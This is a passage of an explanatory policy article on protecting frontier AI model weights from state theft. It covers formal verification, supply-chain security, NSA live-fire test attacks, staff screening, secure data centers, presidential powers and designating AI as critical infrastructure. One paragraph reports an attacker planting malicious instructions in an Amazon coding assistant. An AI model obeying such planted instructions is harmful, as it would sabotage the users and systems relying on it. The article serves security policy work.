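The software work looks easier now than when Nevo proposed it. Engineers can prove mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification requires, but this used to take enormous effort. IFP cites seL4, the small core of an operating system, which took five years to verify. AI has since become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. A proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong, and it doesn't protect against an engineer who has been bribed.

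Secure hardware will probably take the longest to build. A new chip takes years to design and manufacture, and an attacker could tamper with it at the factory or on the way to the data center. Nevo therefore wants the government to trace shipping routes as well as suppliers, and possibly to stockpile critical components. A single lab would struggle to do this because it can't make its suppliers' suppliers answer questions.

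### An option nobody has to use

Nevo's plan is to create "optionality" by developing SL5 tools that labs or agencies could adopt quickly if AI became important enough to national security. Nevo doesn't ask the government to require SL5. Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress, so the country could prepare without first settling how dangerous AI will become.

Several parts of the sprint would help before anyone adopted SL5. A lab that fixes a flaw found in a test attack is safer the same day, and a better chip enclosure is also useful at SL4. But a secure data center would not directly protect weights that a lab still kept in an ordinary one.

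Timing is the bigger problem. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a memo on national security policy for frontier AI, puts China's AI ecosystem about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If a lab started moving to SL5 only after training a model and finding it dangerous, it would have a month or two of its lead left to protect by the time it finished. An intelligence service could also have copied the weights before the lab reached SL5.

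So labs would have to exercise the option before a training run, based on what they expected the model to be able to do. They could agree on a trigger in advance, such as a planned amount of computing power or a test result from the previous model. Without a trigger, every lab would have a reason to wait for more evidence, because moving to SL5 would slow its own researchers and might not slow its competitors'.

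The case for funding the early stages of the option is much stronger than the case for funding a finished building that might stand empty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the country will need SL5, and that a $20 billion program would cut the wait for it from three years to six months. The program would provide an expected half a year of extra protection, so it is worth funding if a year of protection is worth more than $40 billion. If $200 million of studies and prototypes would cut the wait from three years to two, they would provide an expected fifth of a year, and they are worth funding if a year of protection is worth more than $1 billion.

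A shielded building, a power connection and a trained guard force would still be useful in five years, but idle AI chips would be badly out of date. The government could therefore build the facility without chips and install them only when somebody needs them.

A successful sprint would also remove the labs' best current objection to a law requiring SL5, which is that nobody could comply with it. A lab that wants government help but opposes mandates has to accept that the help would make a mandate more practical.

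### Inviting the NSA to break in

Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises in which NSA, Cyber Command and CIA specialists attack strategically important AI systems. They would use physical intrusion, deception of staff and zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker). They would also start some tests with an employee's login to see whether the lab could stop a dishonest engineer. Labs would have to fix critical problems quickly.

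These exercises would help show how secure a lab is, which nobody can observe directly. A commercial testing firm can imitate a criminal gang well, but it has never run a billion-dollar intelligence operation. AI may narrow the gap between such firms and intelligence agencies in software attacks, since the three Hacktron researchers got into OpenAI employees' accounts with Claude's help. It is less useful for imitating a wiretap or a component altered at the factory.

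The government faces a tradeoff when it uses zero-days to test a lab's security. If an NSA team gets in through a secret flaw in a common firewall and tells the lab, the lab can fix the problem, but the NSA may lose a way into foreign networks that use the same firewall. If the team doesn't tell the lab, the lab learns only that its defenses failed. One solution is to start the team inside the network, as if it had already got past the outer defenses. The test then shows whether the lab notices the intruders and limits what they can take, without using up any of the NSA's secret tools.

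The exercises would also need legal preparation. A lab can authorize attacks on its own systems, but not on a cloud company's servers or an employee's home network, and a real intelligence service would try both. The 1947 law that created the CIA denies it internal security functions, so the agency could safely contribute its knowledge of foreign methods while another agency carried out the attacks.

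A sensible exercise would have the team steal a decoy file as large as the real weights, because taking the real ones would create another copy to protect. The lab and the team would also have to agree on how to handle any customer data the team finds and which machines are off limits during a training run.

Britain has a less intrusive model. Since 2014, the Bank of England has run a program in which private testers attack the live systems of important financial firms, using intelligence about the attackers those firms face. An American version could give approved private testers some of the NSA's intelligence, which would be easier to accept for labs that don't want the agency in their networks. The testing would be weaker at SL5 because the testers wouldn't have the best tools.

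IAPS wants the NSA's AI Security Center to extend its industry partnerships to labs for voluntary threat detection. The NSA's December statement about defending the labs, as Lotz quotes it, does not mention test attacks.

### Background checks that a lab can't run alone

Nevo wants CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to develop screening for people with access to sensitive AI systems, and says this may require changes to employment law. Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, anyone who wants to enter the protected parts of a plant unescorted must pass a psychological assessment and checks of their identity, work history, credit and criminal record. The plant's private operator runs the program, and the law lets it send fingerprints for an FBI records check. Supervisors watch for worrying changes in behavior, and people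 refused access can ask for a review.

Unlike a security clearance, this lets the plant's operator decide who gets in, and a foreign citizen can qualify. Both differences would suit a lab. An AI version would avoid much of the harm of a citizenship rule, unless Congress added one.

Labs would need several legal changes to copy it:

- Congress would have to give labs access to FBI criminal records for these jobs, because private employers can't normally search them.
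- Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, so a lab that wanted them would need an exemption. Their accuracy is doubtful enough that Congress could reasonably refuse.
- Federal and state laws restrict how employers use credit reports and criminal records. A new law would have to say which of those limits still apply.
- Anti-discrimination law makes it risky to treat applicants differently because of their nationality. Congress could keep that protection and specify which foreign ties a lab may ask about.

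None of these changes would let a lab read intelligence files. An agency could instead check an applicant's name against its own records and tell the lab only that it had a concern. That would protect the agency's sources, but the applicant might lose a job without learning why. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could read the file and decide whether the concern was justified.

When spies are rare, even good screening flags more honest people than spies. Suppose two of the 1,000 people with sensitive access at a lab are spies. If screening catches half the spies and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else, it will flag one spy and about 20 honest people. A lab that dismissed everyone it flagged would lose about 20 good employees and still have a spy. A flag should lead to a closer look, and the lab would still need to require two people to approve each copy of the weights.

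Nevo also suggests that a few key employees may eventually need government protection. This is reasonable for someone who could defeat a lab's security alone, since an intelligence service might threaten that person's family instead of offering money. But it would be cheaper to design the security so that nobody could defeat it alone.

### A data center built for secrecy and speed

The government already runs secure data centers for classified work, but IFP explains that they don't have to meet demanding speed and scale requirements. AI data centers link huge numbers of chips at very high speed and need enormous amounts of power and cooling. Designers have optimized them for performance, not security. In 2025, IFP wrote that no AI training data center had reached even SL4, though it thought one could within a few years. It wanted the Pentagon to build and run a pilot cluster at that level.

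Nevo proposes three stages, starting with a feasibility study that would also consider converting existing buildings. The Pentagon or the Energy Department would then fund small prototypes that run finished models but don't train new ones. A prototype could also serve as emergency storage for a model found to be dangerous after training. The full-scale facility would come last, and Nevo expects it to cost tens of billions of dollars.

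The government would own that facility and operate it through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories. At most of these, the government owns the site, and a company, university or nonprofit runs it under contract. An AI lab using the facility could keep ownership of its model. But the parties would have to settle in the contract who gets the chips when two labs want them, and whether officials may use a model stored there.

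The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives a very different figure, estimating that closing existing gaps by 2030 would take at least $2 billion in extra cyber and physical defenses, alongside $500 billion in extra AI computing. It focuses on keeping data centers running through power failures, cyberattacks and physical attacks, which is a less demanding goal than SL5. Nevo's figure also covers a complete facility, including chips and power equipment that labs would have to buy anyway. The extra cost of SL5 security is therefore probably between the two, and building a prototype is the best way to find out.

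Public work on such a facility in 2026 consisted mostly of documents, including RAND's SL5 design and the NIST draft on data centers. After the release of Mythos Preview, IAPS was still asking agencies to start "a small-scale secure inference pilot" to test cost and feasibility. None of these documents reports a finished pilot or the funding or construction of a full-scale facility.

In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centers, mainly to add computing power quickly. That January, OpenAI also agreed to run one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that such collaboration can strengthen defense research but makes intellectual property theft more damaging. These partnerships give the government practice in hosting frontier models, but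 they don't protect the copies that labs keep elsewhere.

IFP also proposes that the government set up "Special Compute Zones" to get private companies to build secure sites. The zones would be for clusters of at least five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The government would speed up permits and help companies get power equipment if they accepted strict security requirements. Competition could then push labs toward better security instead of away from it, because a lab with better security would get its electricity sooner. The offer would lose its appeal if officials gave fast permits to everyone.

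### What a president could do without a new law

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". Their article, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, appeared on November 30, 2026, in *Just Security*, an online journal of national security law. They address it to the president, who can act faster than Congress but has to work within existing powers.

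Several of those powers could support parts of the sprint. The most flexible come from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense.

| Power | Legal basis | Possible use for lab security | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put some contracts ahead of others | Defense Production Act, Title I | Get turbines and transformers to a secure data center first | Somebody still has to pay for the building |
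| Lend money or promise to buy | Defense Production Act, Title III | Create a market for tamper-resistant hardware | Congress controls the money |
| Require companies to report | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Ask each lab how it protects its weights | A report doesn't improve security by itself |
| Offer federal land | Energy Department land laws | Provide sites in return for an agreed security level | It binds only labs that want the land |
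| Declare a critical infrastructure sector | Homeland security law | Give labs a lead agency and free services | It doesn't set a security level |

*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes how the Biden administration used the act's reporting power to make developers share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order behind those reports, but the act didn't change, so a president could ask for reports again and put security first.

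None of these powers clearly lets a president order every lab to reach SL4. Such an order would probably be challenged in court, and in 2026 judges disagreed about how broadly officials could apply national security laws against Anthropic. A president has a stronger legal basis for offering labs help with conditions attached.

### Is AI critical infrastructure?

A 2001 US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on the country's security, economy or public health. The government recognizes 16 sectors, including energy, finance and water. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the president to add AI, with CISA as the lead agency. The group's definition of the sector includes model weights, data centers, AI chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

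The group applies four tests that CISA has proposed: whether a sector is coherent, whether its failure would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave its risks poorly managed, and whether it would benefit from coordination. The group's best evidence is for the second test, because many industries now depend on a few models. It cites an attacker who slipped malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations in July 2025. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running.

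This evidence concerns sabotage. Theft fits the legal definition poorly, because a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of every American lab without incapacitating any of their models. An agency that took the definition literally might focus mostly on keeping AI services running and do little to protect weights.

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a designated sector can get incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, often for free, and has a stronger claim on agencies' limited resources. Designation may also bring new duties. Under a 2022 law, CISA must require companies in critical sectors to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, and designation would make it harder for a lab to argue that it wasn't covered. Designation doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so Americans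 for Responsible Innovation also wants Congress to let the executive branch set one.

The Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets, made the opposing case in an earlier paper, calling critical infrastructure policy "simply unfit for any AI regulatory task" because of its unclear boundaries and vast scope. The proposed AI sector has this weakness because it covers everything from chip factories to chatbot services, which need very different protection. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that frontier models could instead come under an existing sector such as information technology. He also noted that the space and cloud computing industries had asked for their own designation.

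Hayden expected agencies to fight over who would lead. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that CISA wasn't on the president's new AI task force, and experts warned that the group might struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. Designation would be more useful to labs if it came with a properly staffed lead agency. Without one, labs would gain a title and possibly a reporting duty, but little help.

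### Who should pay, and who would have control?

Labs are among the most valuable private companies in the world, so taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay for the labs' security. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries under an increasingly broad definition of national defense. A lab seeking a subsidy could similarly describe almost any new data center as a security project.

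The argument for public money is that much of the benefit is public. In the earlier spending example, taxpayers could cover the imaginary lab's $320 million loss from better security, and the country would still come out $1.6 billion ahead. But a mandate would produce the same protection and make the lab pay for it. Subsidies also reward labs for putting off spending on good security, since a company that had already paid for it would get less. The government could reduce this problem by requiring labs to pay for everything up to SL3 and charging them rent for anything it builds for them above that level.

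The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* supports government help and cites an FBI estimate that Chinese espionage and intellectual property theft cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. That figure covers every industry, so it doesn't show how much to spend on a few AI labs.

A harder objection to answer is that a government-owned facility would give the state too much control over the models inside it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department needed an unusual export order to get two Anthropic models taken offline. If the models had been running only in a government-owned building, officials could have simply closed the building. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) uses the 18-day episode to argue for something between inaction and a shutdown. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint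 State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes the June executive order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. A lab would have few rights as a tenant in a facility created the same way.

A lease could require a court order before officials restrict a lab's access, except in a short emergency. The Energy Department would be a safer landlord than the Pentagon, which is still in court with Anthropic. Even with a good lease, a lab with nowhere else to run its best model would be in a weak position, so there should be more than one site and more than one owner.

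### Will it be ready in time?

If the government had started the sprint when Nevo proposed it in 2025, it might have finished in 2027 or 2028. If it started in January 2027, it would finish in 2029 or 2030. A secure building would still be useful then, even though today's models will be obsolete, because it protects whichever model is inside it, and the models of 2030 will probably be more worth stealing.

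The delay is a serious problem if the models that most need protection arrive before it ends. A lab might automate most of its own research in 2027 while the secure data center is still at the feasibility-study stage. The government should therefore begin with measures that take months, since new chips and large buildings would help only later. It could run the first test attacks under a contract with a willing lab, and a small prototype could hold one or two finished models long before a full-scale site could train new ones.

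A lab could also close the gap by waiting to train the model until the protection was in place. Anthropic's voluntary delay in late 2026 was for at least six weeks, but waiting for an SL5 training site would take years. No lab has offered to wait that long alone.
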